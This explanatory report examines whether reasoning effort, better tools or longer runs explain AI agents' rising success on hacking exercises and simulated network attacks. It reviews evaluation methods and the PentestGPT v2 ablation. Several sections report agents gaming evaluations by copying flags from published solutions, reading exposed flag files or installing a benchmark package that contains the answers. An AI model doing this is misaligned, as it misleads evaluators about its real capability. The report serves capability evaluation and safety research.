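# Reasoning effort, tool use and task length as causes of AI hacking gains

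## What are the three explanations, and what gains must they explain?

An AI agent is a language model that issues commands to a computer and uses each result to choose the next command itself. In late 2023, the best models failed most hacking exercises meant for apprentices. By April 2026, an agent had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish. Three explanations for this rise concern how people run the models: agents now reason more before each action, they have better tools, and evaluators let them work for longer. A fourth, competing explanation is that the underlying models are better.

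### How an agent works

A turn is one model call together with the command it triggers. Suppose someone asks an agent which file in a folder mentions saffron. The agent's first command lists the folder, which contains forty text files and a compressed archive. Its second searches the text files for the word and finds nothing. Its third unpacks the archive, and its fourth searches the unpacked files and finds the word in a recipe. The agent needed four turns before it could report the recipe's name.

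The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold, sends it instructions, executes its commands, returns the output and manages its memory. A tool is anything the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a command line, a web browser or a specialised security program. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a simple and common arrangement for their software and mathematics tasks. Their scaffold was of the "ReAct" type, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the tools were a command line and the Python programming language.

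Evaluators measure text in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The context window is the most text that a model can take in at one call, and the smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. The record of a long run exceeds the window, so their scaffold used compaction. Once the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier turns. Token counts rise quickly because the model rereads the record at every turn, and the budgets in this study count both what it reads and what it writes. An agent with a record of 100,000 tokens uses 2.5 million tokens in 25 turns.

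Most of the evidence on hacking comes from two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained exercise in which the agent must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to recover a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attacker must complete many linked steps across several machines to reach a goal.

### Four ways to turn a failure into a success

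If the scaffold had stopped the saffron run after two turns, an evaluator would have recorded a failure. Several changes could have prevented this failure. With more reasoning before the second command, the model might have identified the archive in the listing. A search tool that looks inside archives would have found the word at once. Two more turns would have been enough. A better model might have started with the archive, given the same reasoning allowance, tools and turn limit.

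Evaluators can set reasoning, tools and run length directly. Reasoning effort is the amount of text that the model may generate to think before it acts, and evaluators control it with a thinking mode, an effort level or a token allowance per call. They can limit the run by capping turns, tokens, time or spending. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens per call and, in their main experiment, 5 to 30 million tokens for the whole run. Reasoning tokens count towards the total, so under a fixed token limit, an agent that thinks more at each turn gets fewer turns.

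The explanations also overlap because run length and reasoning effort both depend on the model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that extra budget rarely changed results on hacking tasks until recently, because many models lost track of the state of the task, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches. Longer runs helped little until newer models could use them. An evaluator can turn reasoning up or down, but a developer first has to train a model that reasons well. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, better reasoning and more sophisticated scaffolds probably interact. If so, the separate contributions of reasoning, tools, run length and the model will not add up neatly to the total gain.

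### Three meanings of "horizon"

The length of a "long-horizon" attack may refer to human time, attack depth or the run limit. Human time is how long a skilled person would need to complete the task, and a model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds at a stated rate. Attack depth is the number of dependent stages in the task. The run limit is how long the evaluator lets the agent work. AISI's range "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours and has 32 steps, and agents can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

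These quantities can easily vary independently, since an agent may spend one turn or two hundred on a single stage. Step counts are a poor guide to difficulty because they depend on how a range's designers divide up the work. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* lists only 7 steps for Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, yet the first model to finish The Last Ones could not at first finish Cooling Tower.

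Human time is also an imperfect measure, since AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard. But it does track how long a run an agent needs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 CTFs and 211 software tasks. These runs used thousands of tokens for tasks that would take a human a minute, and millions for tasks that would take an hour. Individual tasks varied widely around this trend, but the trend means that a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

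### The record on exercises and ranges

AISI has tested successive models since 2023, so its results cover the whole rise. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sets out the four levels into which AISI sorts its CTFs, based on the experience a human would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (roughly one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (ten or more). In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. By late 2025, the best averaged 50%.

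No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded on such tasks 73% of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives its scores on the easier levels as about 95% for non-expert tasks, 85% for apprentice tasks and 93% for practitioner tasks.

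A larger token budget may account for part of the rise from zero to 73% on expert tasks. Mythos Preview had up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the practitioner and expert levels, whereas AISI had given every model, old and new, at most 2.5 million on the easier levels. If the older models also had the smaller limit on the expert tasks, Mythos Preview had twenty times their budget there. Expert tasks are also few, with only eight in the 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons over time.

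The Last Ones gives a cleaner comparison. AISI built it because CTFs test skills one at a time, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps. The range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets, and its 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic two months earlier, averaged 16. Both models had 100 million tokens per attempt, so a larger token budget cannot explain the gap.

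In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later version) of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. On Cooling Tower, the earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the industrial equipment. These first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger than its rise from three completions to six on The Last Ones, which could easily be luck with ten attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

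Both ranges are easier than most real targets because they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Models have since solved newer, harder tests too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to compromise. However, in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may reflect less hacking skill than they appear to.

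### How fast the time horizon grew

AISI also summarizes its CTF results as a time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that a model would solve 80% of the time. It measured how long experts took on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, then fitted a curve relating the model's success rate to human time. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

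In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The estimates probably differ partly because they cover different periods. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the 8-month trend in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* starts in early 2023. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were later well above both trends, and AISI wrote in May that it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The token cap was 2.5 million for all the data behind the 4.7-month estimate, so larger token budgets cannot explain the rise in that data.

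Other groups find similar growth rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten professional security experts, put the doubling time at 5.7 months since 2024. For software engineering, results from the evaluator METR imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and finds Mythos Preview some 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 2 to 3 months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is smaller than AISI's chart might suggest, but still large for a single release.

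A time horizon can be measured only while a model still fails some of the longer tasks, and AISI had too few tasks that the models failed. Only six tasks in its suite took humans eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. AISI could no longer tell at what task length the models would become less reliable, so the upper error bounds became very wide. It could calculate a horizon at all only because the cap lowered the models' success rates, which were too high without it.

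In AISI's later estimate, published in *More compute, more capability*, the horizon depends on the token budget per task. For the best models, it is roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across models from the preceding year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. The 14-hour figure is somewhat doubtful. It exceeds the longest task in the suite as of May, so it is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. But AISI also reports that another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours with the same increase in tokens, so the 14-hour figure is not the only evidence that the horizon depends on the budget.

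### Why the split matters

How a gain spreads depends on its cause. Anyone who can pay can buy a longer run. AISI calculated that, at the prices developers advertised in July 2026, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper two, which got less far, are open-weight models that anyone can download. To the extent that budget drives the gains, models already in circulation can do more than low-budget tests suggest, and this extra ability becomes cheaper to use as token prices fall. Better scaffolds spread in a similar way, because people can build or copy them without waiting for a developer. A gain from a new model arrives with its release, and the developer of a closed model can decide who gets it. The Decoder reported that Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 companies. Restricting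 a closed model delays wider access to similar abilities for only a limited time, since AISI's July comparison put the two open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones of similar ability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a joint British and American assessment the same month found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

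## How can reasoning, tools and run length be tested separately?

An evaluator can measure what one setting contributes by keeping the model, tasks and scaffold the same, changing only that setting, and repeating every attempt. Scores published at different times rarely allow this comparison because other settings may also have changed. For example, the token budget may have changed in AISI's expert-level results.

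### Changing one setting at a time

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) started from a fixed configuration and changed one setting at a time on CTFTiny, a set of 50 CTF challenges. One setting was the cap on how much text the model could write in a single call. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38 challenges with the default cap of 4,096 tokens, and fewer with either half or double that cap. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with the default cap and 10 with the doubled one.

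Each of these scores comes from one attempt per challenge. Models generate text partly at random, so a second round would give somewhat different totals. For a score of 38 out of 50, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is up to three challenges. A drop of a few challenges could therefore be chance, but GPT-4.1's drop from 20 to 10 is probably too large to be explained by chance.

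Repeating runs also protects against choosing a setup that scored best by luck. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five scaffold components on question-answering tasks. The agent with only tools had the best single-round score of all 32 combinations, 0.284 out of 1, but averaged 0.233 over ten rounds.

An evaluator should also check that a new setting changed what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 attempts by nine models on 71 CTFs. AISI set reasoning to "high" wherever a model offered it and allowed 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, but the reasoning models from one of the two developers hardly used any. If AISI had compared "high" with "low" for those models, it would probably have found no benefit from reasoning, because they would have barely reasoned at either setting.

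### How extra reasoning uses up turns

As reasoning and run length share a token budget, an evaluator can calculate how many turns extra reasoning costs. Suppose that each turn adds *d* tokens to the transcript, counting the model's reasoning, its command and the command's output. If the model rereads the whole transcript at every turn, it processes *d* tokens at turn 1, 2*d* at turn 2 and *nd* at turn *n*. The total for *n* turns is

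*d* + 2*d* + … + *nd* = *d*·*n*(*n* + 1)/2 ≈ *d*·*n*²/2.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) and *The Harness Effect* (2026) both derive that total token use grows quadratically with the number of turns when an agent resends its full history at every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a 100-turn run uses about 10 million tokens in total, although the finished transcript contains only 200,000.

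The same formula gives the number of turns that a budget allows: *n* ≈ √(2 × budget / *d*). If extra reasoning doubles *d* to 4,000, then 10 million tokens allow about 71 turns instead of 100. A test of extra reasoning would therefore also shorten the run by 29%. If the success rate stays the same, the lost turns may have cancelled out a benefit from the extra reasoning. Because of the square root, doubling the number of turns requires four times the budget.

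Some scaffolds weaken this trade-off by dropping old reasoning. AISI's agent in the transcript review passed earlier messages back to the model without the reasoning behind them. Each piece of reasoning therefore uses tokens only once, when the model writes it, because the model never rereads it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) likewise notes that, for commercial models that hide their reasoning, long reasoning raises cost and delay but does not necessarily lengthen later inputs.

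Compaction also changes the total by stopping the transcript from growing beyond a fixed size, so total token use rises roughly in proportion to the number of turns. The table below shows how many turns would fit into 10 million tokens under each arrangement. It assumes that the extra 2,000 tokens per turn are all reasoning. For compaction, it assumes the 130,000-token trigger that McFadyen and colleagues set and summaries of 10,000 tokens.

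| What the scaffold does with the transcript | Turns at 2,000 tokens each | Turns at 4,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 100 | 71 |
| Drops old reasoning | 100 | 99 |
| Replaces old turns with a summary | about 160 | about 140 |

With compaction, the agent loses few turns when the text per turn doubles, but it goes through four summaries instead of two, and each may omit a detail it needs later. AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to the institute's evaluation software, describes several alternatives to summaries. One deletes the oldest messages, and another deletes old reasoning first and then old command results, by default keeping only the three most recent results. A test of reasoning effort can therefore give different results in two scaffolds that treat old text differently.

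The type of run limit also matters. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, a token limit in the same software normally counts everything the model reads and writes, including repeated text the provider has stored, or "cached", from an earlier call. An evaluator can instead count only what the model writes. Rereading then doesn't use up the limit, but a model that writes twice as much per turn gets half as many turns. A spending limit counts rereading only slightly, because cached text is cheap. In the guide's example prices for one model, a cached token costs a twentieth as much as a new input token and a hundredth as much as a token the model writes.

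An evaluator can isolate the effect of reasoning by capping turns instead of tokens and reporting how many tokens the agent used, or by setting a token budget so large that the agent almost never reaches it.

### Why changing one setting misses interactions

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the saffron example, extra turns would not help an agent whose tools could not unpack the archive. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) explains that changing one component at a time cannot reveal an interaction, because two components that help only in combination show no benefit when tested separately. Evaluators can detect interactions with a full factorial design, which tests every combination of settings.

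The next table gives invented success rates for an agent that can have more reasoning (R), better tools (T), a larger token budget (B), or any combination of these.

| Added to the basic agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| R | 15% |
| T | 20% |
| B | 10% |
| R and T | 35% |
| R and B | 20% |
| T and B | 30% |
| R, T and B | 60% |

Adding all three to the basic agent raises the success rate by 50 points. Added one at a time, reasoning raises it by 5 points, tools by 10 and the larger budget by 0, for a total of 15. Starting from the full agent, removing only reasoning lowers the rate by 30 points, removing only tools lowers it by 40 and removing only the larger budget lowers it by 25. These losses total 95 points, nearly twice the gain from adding all three.

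The larger budget adds 0 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes last. The Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, averages each setting's gain over all possible orders, of which there are six for three settings. The budget adds 0 points in the two orders where it comes first, 5 where it follows reasoning alone, 10 where it follows tools alone, and 25 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 65/6, or 10.8 points. The same calculation gives 15.8 points for reasoning and 23.3 for tools, and the three shares add up to 50, apart from rounding.

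They add up because the method splits every joint gain equally among the settings that produce it. The separate effects of reasoning and tools sum to 15 points, but an agent with both gains 25, so the method credits each setting with half of the extra 10. This equal split is a convention. The experiment shows that the two settings produce the extra gain together, and no further data could show that half of it belongs to tools.

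A share of 10.8 points therefore does not predict how much a larger budget would help a particular agent. The larger budget would add 25 points for an agent that already has strong reasoning and good tools, and nothing for the basic agent. The shares also depend on which levels the evaluator compares. A budget twenty times larger might have a bigger share than one twice as large, even though a table would label both "B".

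Shapley values also depend on the model and tasks. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) introduced them as a way to credit an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. Liu later calculated them for the five components, using a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. Tool use had by far the largest value on general-knowledge questions. Reflection, a prompt to evaluate each step, had almost no value there but the second-largest value on mathematics problems. Adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised the score of a model with nearly nine times as many parameters by the same amount. Both figures come from single rounds.

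Interactions are not always large. For the small model, adding up five separate effects accounts for about 92% of the variation among Liu's 32 combinations. However, Liu's agents took at most four reasoning steps per question, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an interaction between run length and any other factor.

The main drawback of a full factorial design is its size, since each additional setting doubles the number of combinations. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) tested all eight combinations of three tools for an agent that translates mathematics into a proof-checking language. Testing eight combinations on AISI's 71 CTFs, with ten attempts each, would take 5,680 attempts, fewer than AISI's transcript review covered. Comparing two models would double that number. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*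 tested eight carefully chosen combinations of four components instead of all sixteen. That design separates each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, but it cannot distinguish all the pairs from one another. The PentestGPT v2 experiment, which tested hacking agents, varied reasoning, tools and planning within one study.

### What a recovered flag proves

Even a complete set of comparisons can mislead if the scores are inaccurate. An evaluator normally counts a CTF challenge as solved if the agent submits the right flag, but agents can obtain flags without hacking anything. A model may reproduce a flag from its training data, find it in a solution published after the original contest, or read it in a file that the designers left exposed.

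*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study ran six strong models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, with the same scaffold and a limit of $3 per attempt. It covers 1,435 attempts. A program called CTF-Abacus then reconstructed each attempt from its execution trace, the record of every command and its output.

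CTF-Abacus assigns each command to a phase of an attack, such as gathering information, analysing weaknesses or exploiting them. It then finds the first command that exploits the target and the first appearance of the flag. If the exploit came first and the flag came from the target, the success is "execution-backed". If the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning, human experts decided whether the model had worked it out, remembered or guessed it. Two models from different developers judged every attempt separately. Security researchers then judged 92 attempts again without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the agent had reached the flag without a demonstrated exploit.

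The agents recovered 1,056 flags. An executed attack supported 72.9% of them, and reasoning that the experts could verify supported another 10.9%. The remaining 16.2% had neither. Exposed flags accounted for 151 of these cases, and recall or lookup for only 17.

When Milner and colleagues counted only execution-backed flags, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. This correction is somewhat harsh because it also removes flags that models legitimately worked out by reasoning, as all six models did on one challenge. Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that even a human reviewer cannot always distinguish an exploit from a shortcut on very easy challenges.

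The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. The unsupported share was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench, a widely used set of 40 CTFs from past competitions. Comparing one setting's gain on CTFTiny with another's on Cybench would therefore be misleading. Using the same tasks throughout removes that problem, but it may not remove the bias. An agent needs some way to read files before it can find an exposed flag by accident, and a longer run gives it more time to do so. Some of the apparent gain from tools or run length could come from extra shortcuts. CTF-Abacus did not vary these settings, so it cannot show how much.

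AISI's own results probably suffer less from this problem, even though it found cheating attempts. According to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

### When a tool gain is partly a lookup gain

Web access is the tool most likely to distort a comparison. Human contestants legitimately use it to read about techniques, but an agent can also use it to find the answer itself. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added web search to an existing agent and tested it on NYU CTF Bench, a set of challenges from contests held between 2017 and 2023. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%.

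The transcripts contained 71 cases of cheating. In 63, the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other 8 it used a published solution. On one challenge, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained every flag. If the two success rates cover three models on 180 challenges, as in the main experiment, web search produced 62 extra successes. The 71 cheating cases could account for all 62, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges without cheating.

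Lee and colleagues also describe a challenge on which web search worked as intended. The agent read general tutorials, applied them to the target program and recovered the flag. The agent without web search also solved the challenge, so even this example does not show that web search added any ability.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with web tools on 23 Cybench challenges. The models passed 41.5% of their attempts. In 37.1% of those passes, the model had also tried a shortcut, usually by searching for a published solution or looking for flag files. So in 26.1% of all attempts, the model passed without trying a shortcut.

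The data from Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the models could have solved many of these challenges honestly, so cheating probably explains only part of the 15-point gap that they attribute entirely to it. When the instructions strictly warned against cheating, the share of clean passes rose from 26.1% to 34.4%. GPT-5.4 passed 10 challenges without the warning, only 2 of them cleanly, and passed 7 cleanly with it. On these figures, shortcuts added about 7 points to the average score, but this estimate is rough because each model attempted each challenge only once per set of instructions.

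Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported in late 2025 that models had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the centre's Cybench attempts. In the later experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, the model tried a shortcut and passed in about 15% of attempts. That figure counts every such pass, even if the shortcut did not produce the flag. The later experiment also supplied dedicated search tools, while CAISI's agents had to reach websites through the command line or Python. If the search tools explain part of the difference in cheating, adding them to an agent would raise its score even if its hacking skill stayed the same.

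Memory is harder to detect than lookup because it leaves no search in the transcript. Lee and colleagues tried to measure it with live contests, whose challenges were too new to be in any model's training data. Agents without web search solved 6.3% of the live challenges, compared with 14.4% of those in NYU CTF Bench. Contest ratings suggest the two sets are about equally difficult overall, but the ratings are crude. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty.

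They also told two models not to use any prior knowledge of the challenge, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. But the instruction may have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge as well as remembered solutions, and a difference of 14 successes could be chance. The best way to test web access is to use unpublished challenges, where an agent can look up techniques but has no existing solution to copy.

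### Feedback, refusals and broken tests

In AISI's CTFs, an agent can submit as many flags as it likes, and the attempt ends when it submits the right one. Extra turns can therefore make a failing attempt succeed, but they can't undo a success. Without this feedback, they could, because an agent might find the right answer and then abandon it.

McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without feedback in software, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, but all their hacking data come from runs with feedback. Feedback may have only a modest effect on hacking, since flags often have a recognisable format. Lucky guesses are probably not a serious problem either, since CAISI found in its Cybench transcripts that agents often guessed flags but never correctly.

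Refusals can make a capable model look weak. In AISI's transcript review, one model did not engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. These transcripts had around 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". A longer run would mostly have produced more refusals, and an evaluator who looked only at scores might have concluded that run length does not matter. Similarly, a setting that makes a model refuse less often would raise its score, just as a setting that makes it more skilful would.

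Broken environments hide gains because an agent can't solve an impossible task, however much reasoning, time or tooling it has. Lee and colleagues found faults in 26 NYU CTF Bench challenges, including missing files and incorrect set-ups. A fault can also lead an agent to take a shortcut. Milner and colleagues describe an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, so it read the flag in the solution published in the contest organisers' public code repository. The benchmark recorded this as a success.

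Finally, some evaluators report the average success rate across repeated attempts, while others count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. AISI's transcript review applies the any-success rule to ten attempts, and Lee and colleagues apply it to three. Under this rule, extra attempts raise the score just as a larger budget might, so a fair comparison gives every setting the same number of attempts.

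## What happened when one study varied reasoning, tools and planning?

A study published in February 2026 tested all three factors. It compared five scaffolds, including PentestGPT v2, the researchers' own agent for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Each scaffold ran with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with thinking mode on and off, and each of the 30 combinations had three trials. The researchers also tested PentestGPT v2 while adding its components one at a time, using GPT-5.2 with thinking on.

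The tasks came from three benchmarks of increasing attack depth. XBOW has 104 CTF challenges, each a small web application. The second benchmark has 13 practice machines, on which the agent must work through 9 to 22 subtasks to gain full administrator control. The third, GOAD, simulates a company's Windows network of five computers, where the agent must steal login details on one to reach others.

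Model calls, time and cost all rose steeply with depth. With GPT-5.2 and thinking on, the full agent made a median of 12 model calls per XBOW challenge, which took 3.2 minutes and cost $0.18. A practice machine took 87 calls, 42 minutes and $4.20. The network took 234 calls, about three hours and $28.50.

### The components

The starting agent had a command line, a prompt telling it to react to the latest output, and a memory that kept only the recent part of the record. The first addition therefore shows the effect of better tools over a plain command line, not the effect of having tools at all. After reviewing 200 failed runs, the developers separated failures caused by missing tools or knowledge from failures of planning and memory. They designed the tool layer to address the first kind, and the search and the external memory to address the second.

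The tool layer gives the agent 38 security programs through fixed interfaces. The scaffold rejects badly formed commands before they run and converts each program's output into a standard structure. Ready-made "skills" chain several programs together and switch to an alternative if one fails. The layer also contains a reference library of manuals, known vulnerabilities and general attack procedures. When the agent encounters an unfamiliar service, the scaffold inserts the relevant pages into the prompt. The developers left published solutions out of the library.

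The difficulty-guided search keeps the possible lines of attack as branches of a tree. It scores the difficulty of each branch from four signals, each between 0 and 1:

- *H* is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, relative to the other open branches.
- *E* is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a working login.
- *C* is the share of the context window already full.
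- *S* is the success rate of earlier attempts on the branch.

The formula is

difficulty = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*).

The agent gathers more information when a branch scores above 0.6 and attacks when it scores below 0.3. For scores in between, the model chooses. The scaffold drops a branch that scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

Suppose a branch has the longest estimated route (*H* = 1), weak evidence (*E* = 0.3), a half-full context window (*C* = 0.5) and three attempts, all failed. The scaffold smooths the success rate, *S*, by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which makes it 1/5, or 0.2. The difficulty is 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.1 + 0.16 = 0.77, so the agent gathers more information. If the record then grows to fill 70% of the window, the difficulty reaches 0.81 and the scaffold drops the branch, even if the agent has learned nothing new about the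 target.

The external memory is a database of the hosts, services, login details, open sessions and vulnerabilities the agent has found. At each step, the scaffold gives the model only the entries that matter for the current branch, plus short summaries of related branches. The scaffold starts compressing the record when the context window is 40% full. The developers chose this threshold after testing three models from 2024, which followed over 90% of instructions up to that point but only 61% when the window was 80% full. Newer models may not need compression so early.

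### What each component added

| Agent (GPT-5.2, thinking on) | XBOW challenges | Machines (of 13) | Network hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tool layer and search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tool layer, search and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer made the largest difference on XBOW, where it accounted for 14 of the 31 points gained. It added one machine and no network hosts, while search and memory added one host each. The developers conclude that agents mostly fail short tasks because they use tools badly, and deep ones because they plan badly or lose track of what they have found.

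The agent's behaviour is consistent with the search having an effect. On the 13 machines, PentestGPT v2 switched paths after an average of 5.1 steps, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It made 2.6 successful switches per machine, compared with 0.4. But these figures compare two complete agents, so the new tools and memory may have contributed to the differences.

The search row also combines two changes, the tree and the difficulty score. The best evidence that the score helps comes from the developers' tuning runs, which used an older model and other machines. Agents completed 68.4% of subtasks when difficulty did not affect which branch they explored next, and 73.8% at the setting the developers chose. The developers chose it because it performed best in these runs, so the 5.4-point difference probably overstates the benefit.

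### What thinking added

The next table averages the results over the three models.

| Scaffold | XBOW, thinking off → on | Machines, off → on | Hosts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 44.3% → 51.7% | 6.3 → 7.3 | 1.0 → 1.3 |
| AutoPT | 41.7% → 48.7% | 6.0 → 7.0 | 0.7 → 1.0 |
| PentestAgent | 50.7% → 58.3% | 7.3 → 8.7 | 1.3 → 1.7 |
| VulnBot | 47.0% → 55.0% | 7.3 → 8.7 | 1.3 → 2.0 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 77.7% → 85.0% | 10.3 → 11.7 | 3.0 → 3.7 |

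Thinking helped about equally at every depth. It added an average of 7.5 percentage points on XBOW, 1.2 machines and about 0.5 hosts, which are 7.5%, 9% and 9% of the respective benchmarks. The tool layer helped mainly on short tasks, with gains that fell from 14% to 8% to zero across the same three benchmarks.

Thinking never lowered the score in the 45 comparisons between thinking on and off. It raised the score in 37 and made no difference in 8, all of them on the network, where a gain has to be a whole host to register. The developers write that thinking added 6 to 10 points on XBOW in every configuration, but their agent gained only 3 with Gemini, from 76% to 79%. Scores varied by 2 to 3 points between trials, so that low figure may be chance, and the average over 15 comparisons is more reliable than any one of them.

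Thinking helped PentestGPT v2 on XBOW about as much as it helped the other four scaffolds, so there is little sign that thinking and scaffold interact on that benchmark. The choice of scaffold mattered far more than thinking. PentestGPT v2 averaged about 27 points more than the next-best scaffold on XBOW, with or without thinking. Even without thinking, it beat every other scaffold with thinking on all three benchmarks. Turning thinking off in the full agent with GPT-5.2 reduced performance about as much as removing the memory. The agent scored 76%, 11 machines and 3 hosts without thinking, and 77%, 11 machines and 3 hosts without memory.

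Another experiment found a less consistent effect. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested hacking scaffolds on 22 XBOW challenges, with two attempts at each. Harder challenges earned more points, and the maximum score was 130. When DeepSeek's reasoning model replaced its chat model, one scaffold's score fell from 77 to 68 and another's rose from 88 to 91. With so few attempts, both changes could be chance, but they are a reason not to assume that the 7.5-point average applies to every model.

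### A weak starting agent

The gains in the ablation may be large partly because the starting agent was weak. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran GPT-5.2 in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on the same 104 XBOW challenges. Codex had a command line on a system equipped for security work, but no specialised interfaces, attack-tree search or external memory. It solved 84 challenges in one round and 82 in another, an average of 79.8%.

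The starting agent in the PentestGPT v2 experiment solved 54%. Codex, an ordinary coding agent, did about 26 points better. It also slightly outperformed a partial version of PentestGPT v2 that had the tool layer and search. The full PentestGPT v2 agent beat Codex by only about 5 points.

This comparison is imperfect because Dhakal and colleagues did not run PentestGPT v2 themselves, and because they repaired about 40 challenges, some of which may have been impossible in the earlier experiment. But PentestGPT v2 solved 91% of the challenges with Claude Opus 4.5, so at most 9% were impossible in the copy its developers used. Broken challenges therefore cannot explain most of the 26-point gap.

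Much of the 31-point gain in the ablation may therefore come from fixing weaknesses that a good general agent does not have. The tool layer may add much less than 14 points to an agent like Codex. It could still save money, since PentestGPT v2 had a median cost of $0.18 per challenge and Codex averaged $0.49. However, a few expensive failures can raise an average without affecting a median, and Codex's failed attempts cost $1.43 on average, compared with $0.25 for its successful ones.

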